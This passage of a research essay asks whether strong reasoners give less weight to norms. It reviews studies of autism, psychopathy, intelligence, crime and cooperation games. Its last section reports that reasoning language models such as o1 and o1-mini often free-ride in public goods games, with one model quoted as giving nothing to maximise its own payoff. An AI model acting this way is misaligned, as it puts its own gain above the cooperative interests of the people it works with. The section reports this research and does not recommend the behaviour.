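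Bird and colleagues had tested this hypothesis in a 2010 brain-imaging experiment in which people watched someone close to them receive painful electric shocks. People with more alexithymia showed less activity in the insula, a region that responds both to one's own pain and to other people's. Once the researchers took alexithymia into account, autism made no difference. The hypothesis would also help explain why alexithymia and autistic traits were linked to opposite tendencies in responses to Patil's moral dilemmas. It fits another finding in *Empathy and Autism* that affective empathy varies more among autistic people than among others, as it should if about half of autistic people have alexithymia.

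A more recent study, *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, found neither link in a group of adolescents that included many with strong autistic traits, which counts against the hypothesis. The theory of mind result does little to weaken it, because Bird and Cook proposed alexithymia to explain emotional difficulties, not trouble with false beliefs. The emotion recognition result is a more direct challenge, but it may partly reflect a weakness of the questionnaires. They rely on people to report how well they understand their own feelings, which a person with severe alexithymia may find hard to judge.

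### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstood each other, researchers had looked for the problem only in the autistic person. He called this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes a description of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)", which is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. If both people misread each other, it is arbitrary to call only one of them deficient.

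Non-autistic people misread autistic people. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes an experiment by Edey and colleagues in which participants made triangle animations and then interpreted other people's. As in earlier studies, autistic participants struggled to interpret animations by non-autistic people, but non-autistic participants had similar trouble with animations by autistic people. Research summarised in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found that non-autistic people overestimate how egocentric autistic people are. Autistic people may therefore seem more indifferent than they are because observers misread them.

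Milton's account suggests that autistic people should understand one another better than non-autistic people understand them. The evidence for this is mixed. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which autistic and non-autistic observers found photographs of autistic people's emotional expressions equally hard to read.

The best-known test is *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), by Catherine Crompton and colleagues. As in the game of Telephone, each participant heard a story from one person and retold it to the next in a chain. Some chains were all autistic, some all non-autistic, and some mixed. The autistic chains kept as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost details faster and their members reported less rapport. However, there were only 72 participants, 24 in each condition, according to *Investigating Markers of Rapport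 in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*. With eight people to a chain, there were just three chains of each kind, so one forgetful person near the start of a mixed chain could have greatly affected the result.

In the 2025 study, Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in chains of six, at universities in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They registered their predictions in advance and used a factual passage as well as the fictional story. This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model with no difference between chain types by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. In the story task, autistic chains lost details slightly faster than non-autistic chains, but the researchers had not predicted this and the result was barely significant (p = 0.042).

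Rapport did not follow the predicted pattern either. On a scale from 0 to 500, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated rapport 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. According to the paper's discussion, people preferred learning from someone of their own type, but listeners in autistic chains gave almost the same ratings as listeners in mixed ones. Listeners who knew whether the others in their chain were autistic rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who did not.

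The larger study removes the best evidence that mixing autistic and non-autistic people makes information degrade. It does not overturn the finding that autistic people pass information to each other about as well as non-autistic people do, which *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* also found with a task that relied less on language. Neither result refutes Milton, because retelling a story to a silent listener demands much less mutual understanding than an argument or a joke. Crompton and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have missed difficulties that arise in real conversation.

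### Knowing and caring

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits marked by callousness and lack of remorse, often with antisocial behavior. Psychologists usually assess prisoners for it with a 20-item checklist, scored from an interview and the prisoner's records. Because autistic people and people with psychopathy both have a reputation for lacking empathy, the two groups are easy to confuse.

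In *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 in four groups: boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys, boys with conduct problems but no psychopathic tendencies, and a comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear and less empathy for victims of aggression than the comparison group, but did not differ significantly in taking other people's perspectives. The autistic boys had difficulty taking other people's perspectives, but their reported emotions and empathy for victims were in line with the comparison group's. The boys who only had conduct problems did not differ from the comparison group, so misbehaviour alone does not explain the lower empathy of the boys with psychopathic tendencies.

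If an autistic boy jokes about a classmate's stammer, he may not realise that the joke hurt, and may be dismayed when someone tells him. A boy with psychopathic tendencies who makes the same joke is more likely to have known that it would hurt. Explaining that the joke hurt is likely to help only the autistic boy, though a teacher who saw only the joke might think both boys callous.

These are averages from small groups, and the two profiles are not exact opposites. Song and colleagues' larger body of data shows somewhat lower concern in autistic groups, a difference that Jones and colleagues' study was too small to detect reliably. People with psychopathy tend to be worse than others at recognising emotions such as fear in people's faces, so they too have some difficulty understanding others. Some people have both conditions. In 2006, John Rogers and colleagues studied autistic boys with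 callous traits and found that these traits were not associated with more severe autism. They described such boys as having suffered a "double hit", meaning that the callousness was additional to autism rather than an extreme form of it.

### Do people with psychopathy know what is wrong?

People with psychopathy are the obvious candidates for indifference to norms, but researchers have disagreed about whether they know what the norms require.

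The doubt began with Blair's 1995 study, which tested whether psychopathic offenders distinguish moral rules from conventions, a year before his study of autistic children. He expected the offenders to treat moral wrongs as breaches of convention. Instead, they said that nearly everything was seriously wrong, whether or not the rules allowed it. Blair concluded that they could not tell the two kinds of wrong apart and were condemning everything to show that they had reformed.

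An offender who condemns everything might be hiding an ability to tell moral wrongs from mere rule-breaking. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to rule this out in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 prisoners in advance that people generally consider half of the acts on a list wrong even when no rule forbids them, and asked the prisoners to pick out that half, so condemning everything no longer helped. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores sorted the acts as accurately as prisoners with lower ones, though some individual components of psychopathy predicted accuracy, as did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

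Some philosophers would object that the task measures only whether prisoners know what other people consider wrong. On their view, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least slightly motivated to avoid it. The objection does not affect indifference as defined here, because a prisoner who knows that society condemns an act and why, but is not deterred, still knows what the norm requires, whether or not he sincerely judges the act to be wrong. But the sorting task does not measure how much weight he gives the norm, and the checklist provides only indirect evidence of that. People who score high on the checklist have callous attitudes and often a record of harming people, but they may still give some norms weight.

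### Psychopathy and intelligence

Fictional psychopaths, most famously Hannibal Lecter, are often geniuses. If real psychopathy were correlated with high intelligence, that would be good evidence that strong reasoners tend to be indifferent to norms.

*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), a meta-analysis by Olalla Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will have the higher psychopathy score about 48 times in 100. An earlier meta-analysis of 48 samples, by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013), found no consistent relation.

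The parts of psychopathy relate slightly differently to intelligence, which the total does not show. People who scored higher on the interpersonal part (superficial charm and manipulation) tended to be slightly more intelligent, while those who scored higher on the affective part (callousness and lack of remorse) tended to be slightly less intelligent. The affective part is closer to indifference, and its link with intelligence is in the opposite direction to the stereotype of the clever psychopath. The interpersonal part may make that stereotype believable, since a fluent and manipulative person can seem cleverer than they are.

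Studies of prisoners may miss clever offenders who avoid arrest, which could hide a positive link between intelligence and psychopathy. But studies of students and other people outside prison have not found a clear positive link either.

### Kant, Hume and the conscientious autistic person

Philosophers have used the contrast between autism and psychopathy to revive an old dispute about whether morality rests on feeling or reason. David Hume held that it rests on feeling, and that people care about one another's happiness through sympathy, which passes emotions from one mind to another. Immanuel Kant held that moral action comes from recognising a duty that binds every rational being, whatever that being feels.

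Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that autistic people are evidence for Kant's view that morality rests on reason rather than empathy. Autistic people are often strikingly conscientious even though, on the view Kennett accepted, they lack empathy. So a lack of empathy cannot be what makes people with psychopathy amoral, although they seem to support the idea that morality depends on empathy. In Kennett's view, people with psychopathy lack a concern to act on reasons, which means letting a consideration count against what they want to do even when they would rather ignore it. Many autistic people have this concern, and it leads them to look for principles and hold themselves to them.

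Reason in Kant's sense has little to do with IQ. A person with psychopathy may be excellent at working out how to get what he wants and still not accept that another person's interests give him a reason to stop. If Kennett is right, the moral failing in psychopathy is a failure of reason, so her argument does not support the idea that strong reasoners are indifferent to norms.

In her reply, *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008), Victoria McGeer agreed that autistic people can be moral agents without the usual kind of empathy, but denied that cool reason explains it. In autobiographies by autistic writers, she found a passion for order, a strong need for the world to make sense and for things to be as they should be. This passion can make someone care deeply about rules and be distressed when others break them. She thought Hume was right that morality needs feeling, but that he concentrated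 too much on feelings that pass between people.

Others object to the premise that autistic people lack empathy. Blair found in 1999 that autistic children, like other children, had a stronger bodily response to pictures of people in distress than to neutral pictures. Song and colleagues' figures also count against Kennett's premise, since they show concern that is lower on average but far from absent. Without the premise, her argument cannot show that people can be moral without empathy, but it could still support a weaker conclusion. If autistic people report somewhat less concern than others and keep at least some moral rules more strictly, as in Hu's experiment with the animal-killing group, then something besides concern must help them follow the rules.

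Autistic people's moral motivation could be respect for reasons, a passion for order or the discomfort they report in upsetting situations. These are hard to tell apart from the outside. Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason produces, so even a complete list of an autistic person's emotions might not settle the dispute between Kennett and McGeer.

### Systemizing as a route to morality

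Baron-Cohen denies that his theory predicts immorality in people low in empathizing. He has suggested that people can develop a moral code through either empathizing or systemizing, an idea set out by Greenberg and colleagues, whose team included him and Haidt. A person who relies on empathy might break a rule to spare someone suffering, while a person who relies on systemizing might keep it, because exceptions lead to injustice. The Ten Commandments do not mention empathy, and someone could learn them as a list. Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle is a method for generating such rules. Haidt has attributed the rule-based ethics of Kant and Jeremy Bentham to extreme systemizing.

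The evidence for this proposal is weak. Greenberg and colleagues expected strong systemizers to care more about fairness, which they treat as the most rule-based of the moral foundations, but they found only a weak link, and only among autistic people. Autistic people with more affective empathy also cared more about preventing harm, so their moral concern seems to depend partly on the same feelings as everyone else's.

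However, an average correlation could miss a second route if only people low in affective empathy need it. A better test would measure whether, among such people, strong systemizers behave more fairly than weak ones.

Psychopathy suggests that systemizing alone would not make someone care about moral rules. In Aharoni's study, prisoners who scored high on psychopathy could identify moral rules as well as the others could, but they seemed to have no wish to see the rules kept. Someone who systemizes may want rules kept for the sake of order or consistency, but that wish does not come from understanding the rules.

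## Do better reasoners in general care less about norms?

Autistic people and people with psychopathy are small minorities, and most people who reason well belong to neither group. If the everyday belief is right, people in ordinary samples who score higher on tests of intelligence or reflection should also be less kind, less honest or less law-abiding.

### Intelligence, compassion and generosity

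Personality questionnaires measure kindness as part of agreeableness, one of the five broad traits that most psychologists use. Its two main parts are compassion (concern for others) and politeness, which includes respecting other people's wishes and following rules of good conduct. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) pooled studies of how personality relates to mental abilities. In its main analysis, general mental ability correlated at 0.26 with compassion, which would make intelligent people noticeably more compassionate on average.

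That figure, however, comes almost entirely from one sample. Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students, supplied about 354,500 of the 357,568 people, and pooled averages give large samples more weight. Stanek and Ones repeat the analysis without it in an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, and the correlation falls to −0.01. That leaves only 3,021 people, so the second figure is not very precise. The correlation for agreeableness as a whole, again without Project Talent, is also −0.01, and it is much more secure because it comes from 329,621 people. Intelligent people may be more compassionate than others or about the same, but there is no sign that they are clearly less so.

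The findings on politeness give the everyday belief slightly more support. In the main analysis, politeness correlated at −0.12 with tests of inductive reasoning and −0.16 with tests of quantitative reasoning. A correlation of −0.16 means that, of two people picked at random, the better quantitative reasoner will be the more polite one about 45 times in 100. Stanek and Ones suggest that able people may need good manners less to get what they want. But being responsible and dutiful, which also involves respecting norms, correlated at 0.16 with general ability in the same analysis.

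These are all self-descriptions, and Swedish registers give a better idea of what people do. Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, linked the test scores of 1.2 million people who had enlisted for military service, nearly all of them men, to records of their charitable gifts, voting and cars. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. Turnout in the election studied was 45.5%, so a 31% increase would take it to about 60%.

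Clever people may give and vote more because they grew up in families that encouraged it. To check this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of twins. In the 2023 version of their paper, the twin who scored one standard deviation higher was 26% more likely to give, 11% more likely to vote and 13% more likely to own such a car. Family background therefore seems to explain a good part of the link, especially for voting, but not all of it. Adjusting for income, education and family situation changed the twin results very little. The comparison can't rule out every genetic explanation, because some of the twins were fraternal and so differ in their genes.

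Charities did the paperwork for the tax reduction on gifts, so clever donors probably had little advantage in claiming it. Gifts also did not cluster at the 2,000 kronor a donor had to give to qualify.

Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that none of these behaviours is mainly a way of helping others. Someone may vote out of an interest in politics or buy an electric car because they like gadgets. But most Swedes approve of all three, and each takes time or money. If strong reasoners gave such norms less weight, they would probably do these things less often than other people, but they do them more often.

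### Violent crime

The link between intelligence and crime is stronger, and it also contradicts the everyday belief. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…*, followed 700,514 Swedish men who took the military's intelligence test at about 18. Among those with a full brother in the study, 6.6% had been convicted of a violent crime by 2009. Their statistical model implies conviction rates of about 11% for men who scored one standard deviation below average, 5% for men at the average and 2% for men one standard deviation above it.

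The paper's conclusion states that violent offenders scored more than a standard deviation lower than other men, but its results show smaller gaps of 0.72 standard deviations among full brothers and about 0.6 among half-brothers. With a gap of 0.72, a randomly chosen violent offender would outscore a randomly chosen man without a violent conviction about three times in ten.

One rival explanation is that clever offenders don't get caught. Frisell and colleagues think this is likely to be part of it, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. For detection to explain everything, though, men one standard deviation below average would have to be more than four times as likely to end up with a conviction as equally violent men one standard deviation above it. That seems too much for crimes like assault, where the victim has often seen the attacker. Lower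 intelligence also goes with more delinquency when people report their own offences, according to a review described in *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism*. (Clever offenders may also be better at hiding things from researchers.)

Childhood poverty is another possible explanation for the link, but a weak one. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, a single mother and the size of the home town, the link hardly changed. Poverty may also affect crime less than people assume. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* reports that the first meta-analysis of social class and crime found an average correlation of only −0.09.

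Comparing brothers controls for much more about a family than its income. Between full brothers, the link was about half as strong. On the same model, the rates of 11 and 2 in 100 would become about 8 and 4. Errors in the test explain some of this drop, because they weaken the link more when researchers compare two similar people. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that such errors could not plausibly explain all of it. Something that brothers share, perhaps the way their parents treated them, therefore probably contributes to both low scores and violence.

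Failure at school might also turn less able children towards crime. Some studies found a weaker link after adjusting for school performance, but this is hard to interpret because children's behaviour also affects their marks. Children with lower scores already have more conduct problems before they start school, so school failure cannot be the whole explanation.

Self-control could still explain the link between test scores and violence, since impulsive people may do worse on tests and also be quicker to hit someone. Comparing brothers does not rule this out, because brothers resemble each other in impulsiveness about as much as in intelligence.

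The crime figures are good evidence that strong reasoners break the norm against violence less often, but weak evidence that they care about it more. A man about to throw a punch may control himself because he thinks of the harm to the other man, or because he thinks of prison. If intelligence helps mainly with the second thought, intelligent people will commit fewer crimes without caring more about the norm. They also often have better jobs to lose.

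### Cooperation in repeated and one-shot games

Experimental games can reveal more about people's motives, because researchers can change what players stand to gain. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) used several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. Defecting therefore earns a player more in that round, whatever the other player does.

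The researchers gave students a reasoning test, then invited high and low scorers to separate sessions without explaining how they had divided them. After each round, the same two players had a 75% chance of playing again, and when a game ended, everyone moved to a new partner. At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, while the low scorers had stayed at around 40%.

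The high scorers do not seem to have had better motives. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. They differed in how well they carried out their plans. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. This gained them two points immediately, but their partner often stopped cooperating. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. These players may have had trouble following a rule they accepted. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, high and low scorers kept to their agreements equally well.

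High scorers also cooperated much less when the future mattered less. When the chance of another round fell from 75% to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. The mathematics shows why. Suppose a player has two options, to defect every time or to cooperate until the other player defects. Let p be the chance that the partner is also willing to cooperate on those terms, and δ the chance of another round. Cooperating pays at least as well, on average, if

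p × 48/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × (12 + 25δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ p × (50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)) + (1 − p) × 25/(1 − δ).

When δ is 0.75, cooperating is worthwhile if p, the probability that a partner will do the same, is at least 0.16, or about one in six. When δ is 0.5, p has to be at least 0.38. Cooperation is then much riskier, and the high scorers mostly stopped cooperating.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays more than cooperating, and Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) report that more intelligent people defect more often. Elinder and Erixson list nine laboratory studies of intelligence and generosity, most of which used games in which players divide money or pay into a common fund. More intelligent people gave less in four of the studies and more in three, and the other two found no link. The results also vary with the rules. Proto and colleagues describe a trust game in which one player sends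 money and the other decides how much to send back. Trainee truck drivers with higher IQs sent more when they went first. As responders, they returned more than others did to partners who had sent a lot, and less to partners who had sent little.

Some of the best evidence for the everyday belief that better reasoners care less about norms is that intelligent players defect in one-shot games, where nobody can punish them. But they may defect because they expect their partner to defect. In one-shot games among Spanish students, those with higher reasoning scores cooperated less and also expected less cooperation from others. Someone who is willing to cooperate with anyone who does the same will defect if they expect the other player to. Researchers could separate this from indifference by letting people choose after seeing their partner cooperate.

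### Reflection and sacrificial dilemmas

People who do well on reflection puzzles are somewhat more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save five. Intelligence does not seem to predict the same willingness. In three studies, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019, *Bright mind, moral mind?*) found no relation between intelligence and accepting such sacrifices.

People can accept killing one person to save five because they care about the five or because they are indifferent to killing. The link between reflection and accepting such sacrifices could therefore support or contradict the everyday belief that better reasoners care less about norms. Guy Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that indifference is common, since people with more antisocial traits also accept more sacrifices.

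Process dissociation separates concern for consequences from indifference to harm by adding dilemmas in which the harm achieves little. For example, a study might ask people whether they would torture a man to find a bomb that will kill many others, and whether they would still do it if the bomb would only splash the others with paint. Someone who counts consequences will accept torture in the first case and refuse it in the second. Someone strongly averse to harm will refuse in both cases, and someone indifferent to harm may accept in both.

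The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability O. Otherwise, they refuse to do harm with probability H, and accept it if neither applies. Their chances of refusing are then

- O + (1 − O) × H when the harm achieves little
- (1 − O) × H when the harm saves more people than it hurts.

O is the share of pointless harms a person refuses minus the share they refuse of harms that would save more people. H is that second share divided by 1 − O. Suppose Anna and Ben both refuse 30% of the harms that would save more people, which makes them equally "utilitarian" on the usual score. Anna refuses 90% of the pointless harms, so her O is 0.6 and her H is 0.75. Ben refuses only 40% of them, so his O is 0.1 and his H is 0.33. Anna cares about consequences and is reluctant to hurt people, while Ben shows little sign of either.

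Paul Conway and colleagues used this method in 2018 to re-examine Kahane's findings. They found that people with stronger antisocial traits tended to have a lower H but not a higher O. In other words, callous people accept sacrifices because harm bothers them less, while other people can accept the same sacrifices out of concern for the greater number.

Reflective people mostly resemble Anna more than Ben. In 2019, Nick Byrd and Conway found that people who did better on arithmetic puzzles like the bat and the ball had a higher O, but not a lower H. People who were good at spotting logical errors scored higher on both O and H. An example of such an error is "All flowers have petals; roses have petals; so roses are flowers", where every statement is true but the conclusion does not follow from the other two. In eight studies published in 2021, Indrajeet Patil, who led the 2016 study of autistic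 people's dilemmas, and a different team also found that better reasoning went with more concern for outcomes and had no relation to concern about harm.

If some kinds of reasoning strengthen both tendencies, the two will partly cancel out in the usual score, which may help explain why Bostyn and colleagues found no link with intelligence. The method assumes that people consider consequences first and harm second, and nobody knows whether they do. Still, the studies that use it do not support the idea that reflection makes people care less about hurting others.

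### Does time to think make people selfish?

All of these studies compare different people. Other researchers have tested whether the same kind of person behaves worse after thinking for longer. A 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, seemed to show that people do.

The researchers used a game in which four players each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A player who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, but each of the other three also gets 50 cents. People who decided quickly gave more than people who decided slowly. Generous people might just be quicker to decide, so the researchers also made some players decide within ten seconds and others wait at least that long. The players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more.

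Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017, following a preregistered plan. Comparing everyone assigned to hurry with everyone assigned to wait, they found that the hurried group gave 0.4 percentage points less. In the original data, the same comparison had shown the hurried group giving 8.6 points more.

The explanation is probably that the original 2012 analysis left out people who broke the time limits. In the replication, about two thirds of the people told to hurry missed the deadline. When the laboratories applied the same exclusion, the hurried players gave about 10 points more, which looks like a successful replication. But the people who met the deadline were not a random sample. They may have already decided to give, while those tempted to keep the money took longer. Excluding the slower people would then make the hurried group look more generous even if hurrying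 changed nobody's mind.

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 people to test his social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people intuitively do what usually benefits them in daily life, but when they deliberate, they do what benefits them in the situation at hand. Cooperating with people one will meet again is usually beneficial, so it becomes a habit, which players follow in the laboratory unless they stop to think. The hypothesis predicts that deliberation will reduce cooperation only in games where cooperating cannot benefit the player. The pooled results fitted this prediction. When researchers encouraged intuition, there was 17% more cooperation in those games and no significant difference in games where cooperating could benefit the player.

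Rand has blamed the failed replications on people missing the deadline. If he were right, studies in which more people kept to the time limits should find larger effects, but later pooled data show no sign of this. Some of the studies in such analyses also encourage intuition by telling people to trust their feelings, which may hint that the researcher wants them to be generous. The effect of thinking time on cooperation is probably much smaller than the 2012 paper suggested, and may be zero.

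The evidence on honesty is somewhat better for Rand's theory, but the results depend on who a lie would hurt. Valerio Capraro found in 2017 that time pressure made people more honest in a game where they could gain by deceiving another player. With Jonathan Schulz and Rand, he found the same in 2019 with 1,389 people, after fixing some flaws in the earlier design. In other experiments, people privately roll a die and are paid according to the number they report, so lying harms no particular person. A meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2019) found that encouraging intuition led to more lying when the victim was abstract in this way, but made no clear difference when an identifiable person would lose out. Time to think can therefore make people more or less honest, depending on the situation.

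Rand's theory would also explain the results of Proto and colleagues quite well. Deliberation helps people see what benefits them, so it leads to cooperation in long games and defection in short ones. On this view, reasoning makes behaviour more sensitive to the situation, and how well someone reasons is only weak evidence of how much they care about norms.

### Moral concerns and rejected conventions

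The strongest support for the everyday belief comes from questionnaires about what people consider morally important. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates tested 1,320 British adults in two studies published in 2025. They used a newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire, which has six foundations because it splits Fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values* reports that people who scored higher on verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning gave less weight to all six, including Care.

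This finding is hard to reconcile with the Swedish registers, in which clever men gave more to charity. One possible reason is that people who score lower on ability tests tend to agree more with questionnaire statements, whatever the statements are about. High scorers would then endorse every value less strongly, even values that conflict, such as equality and proportionality. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* also points out that the data are correlational and come only from self-reports in one Western country. Clever people may be more reluctant to call a value extremely important without knowing the circumstances, but still act on it.

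The findings on reflection are narrower. *Bound Together for God and Country* (Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues, 2020) links a less reflective thinking style to stronger support for Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, and through them to religious belief and political conservatism. Scores on the Systemizing Quotient were almost unrelated to any of the moral foundations.

Libertarians are the group that best fits the image of the unemotional reasoner. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer et al., 2012) compared 11,994 self-described libertarians with much larger numbers of liberals and conservatives on a research website. The libertarians solved more reflection puzzles, enjoyed thinking more, and scored higher on systemizing and lower on empathizing. They also gave less weight than liberals to Care and Fairness, and less weight than conservatives to Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity.

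But the original questionnaire had no section on liberty. When Iyer and colleagues asked about it separately, libertarians valued it more than either of the other groups did. The five standard scores alone make libertarians' morals look weak because they leave out a principle that libertarians hold strongly. The libertarians in the study had also chosen to take part and liked filling in surveys about morality, and most people who reason well are not libertarians.

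Someone who thinks about a convention and rejects it may still care about other norms. Haidt has used the story of a family who cook and eat their dog in private after a car kills it. Many people call this wrong but struggle to name anyone it hurts. People who trust their intuitions tend to condemn such acts more harshly, and prompting people to deliberate makes them more lenient. A reflective person who sees nothing wrong with what the family did knows the norm but gives it no weight, and so is indifferent to that norm by the definition used here. But if their reason is that the family harmed nobody, they are applying another norm, the one against causing harm, so calling them indifferent to norms in general would be misleading.

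People can also invent reasons for what they have already decided, and clever people may be especially good at it. A man who explains at length why fare-dodging is a victimless crime might have thought carefully about public transport, or he might just not want to buy a ticket. His explanation sounds the same either way. We learn more from whether he sticks to the principle when it puts him at a disadvantage, for example by giving up his seat to a passenger who paid.

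## Do language models follow norms less when they reason first?

Researchers testing whether reasoning weakens people's regard for norms have to compare different people or try to control how long each person thinks, and people told to hurry often don't. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, are easier to experiment on because researchers can often make the same model answer at once or write out its reasoning first. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained or set to write out intermediate steps before it answers. If reasoning makes machines indifferent to norms, a model should follow norms less often when it writes out these steps than when it doesn't.

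The results depend on the task. In games played for points, models that reason first have often cooperated less, although newer studies show this much less clearly. But when a model advises someone whether to tell the truth, reasoning first makes it recommend honesty more often.

### Cooperation in the public goods game

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play the public goods game that Rand, Greene and Nowak used in their 2012 study of people. In Li and Shirado's version, each of the four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a common fund.

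If everyone contributes, the fund grows from 400 points to 800 and each player ends up with 200. If one player keeps their points while the others contribute, the fund grows from 300 to 600, leaving the contributors with 150 each and the player who kept their points with 250. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100. This is a social dilemma because each player earns 50 points more by keeping their points, whatever the others do, but all four do worse if they all keep than if they all contribute.

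OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without separate reasoning steps, contributed in 96 of 100 games, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Li and Shirado made similar comparisons with models from three other developers, and also used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one player decides how many of 100 points to give to another who has none. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second is for the model with it.

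| Models compared | Public goods game: contributed in 100 games | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in 100 games | Dictator game: average points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100, 2 | 96, 3 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 | 41, 32 |

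The model with reasoning was less generous in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed to the common fund almost as often with reasoning as without it. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 games, about as rarely as o1 did with reasoning. The developer's training can therefore matter as much as whether the model reasons.

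Most of the pairs are also imperfect comparisons, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the same model played with its reasoning switched off and on. It shows the smallest drop in the public goods game.

Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o itself to reason in a set number of written steps. With fifteen steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o chose the steps, and in one trial the last of five was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model following that step would probably keep its points.

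Groups of four then played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to exclude the points each group was given. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group whose four members contributed in every round would gain 4,000. On that reading, the GPT-4o groups contributed about 98% of the time and the o1 groups about 19%.

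In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, which fell as the rounds went on. But o1 also contributed more when it played with GPT-4o, so it was not just following a rule never to cooperate.

### Rewards and punishments

A player can also support a norm by enforcing it, which requires a different kind of sacrifice. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment with people to test whether models would make that sacrifice. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 points and joined one of two groups, each with its own common fund. The fund grew by 60% and the members shared it equally, so a contributor in a group of seven got back only 0.23 of a point for each point contributed.

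One group had no means of enforcement. Members of the other had 20 extra points to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each point spent on a reward gave the recipient one point, and each point spent on punishment took away three.

The four models without reasoning steps contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 points on average and never gave five or fewer. People in the original experiment averaged 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave five points or fewer about 69% of the time. It joined the group with enforcement only 28% of the time, and in one round its stated reason for giving nothing was that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

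But when a single reasoning model was tested at different levels of reasoning effort, it contributed more as effort increased. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, and it contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 points respectively, though the last figure comes from a single run. If reasoning itself caused free-riding, contributions should have fallen.

At high effort, o3-mini earned 37 points per round, less than the 40 each copy would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Heavy punishment is probably part of the reason, since each point spent on it destroys four points in all. People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

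### Newer models

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, most of them newer. In cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than the model's size, generation or reasoning capability.

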